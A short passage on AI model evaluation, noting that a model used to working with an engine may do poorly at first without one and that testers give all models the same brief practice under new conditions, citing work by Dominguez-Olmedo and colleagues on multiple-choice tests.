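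A model that has always worked with an engine may do badly at first without one. Testers should therefore give every model the same brief practice under the new conditions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with multiple-choice tests.
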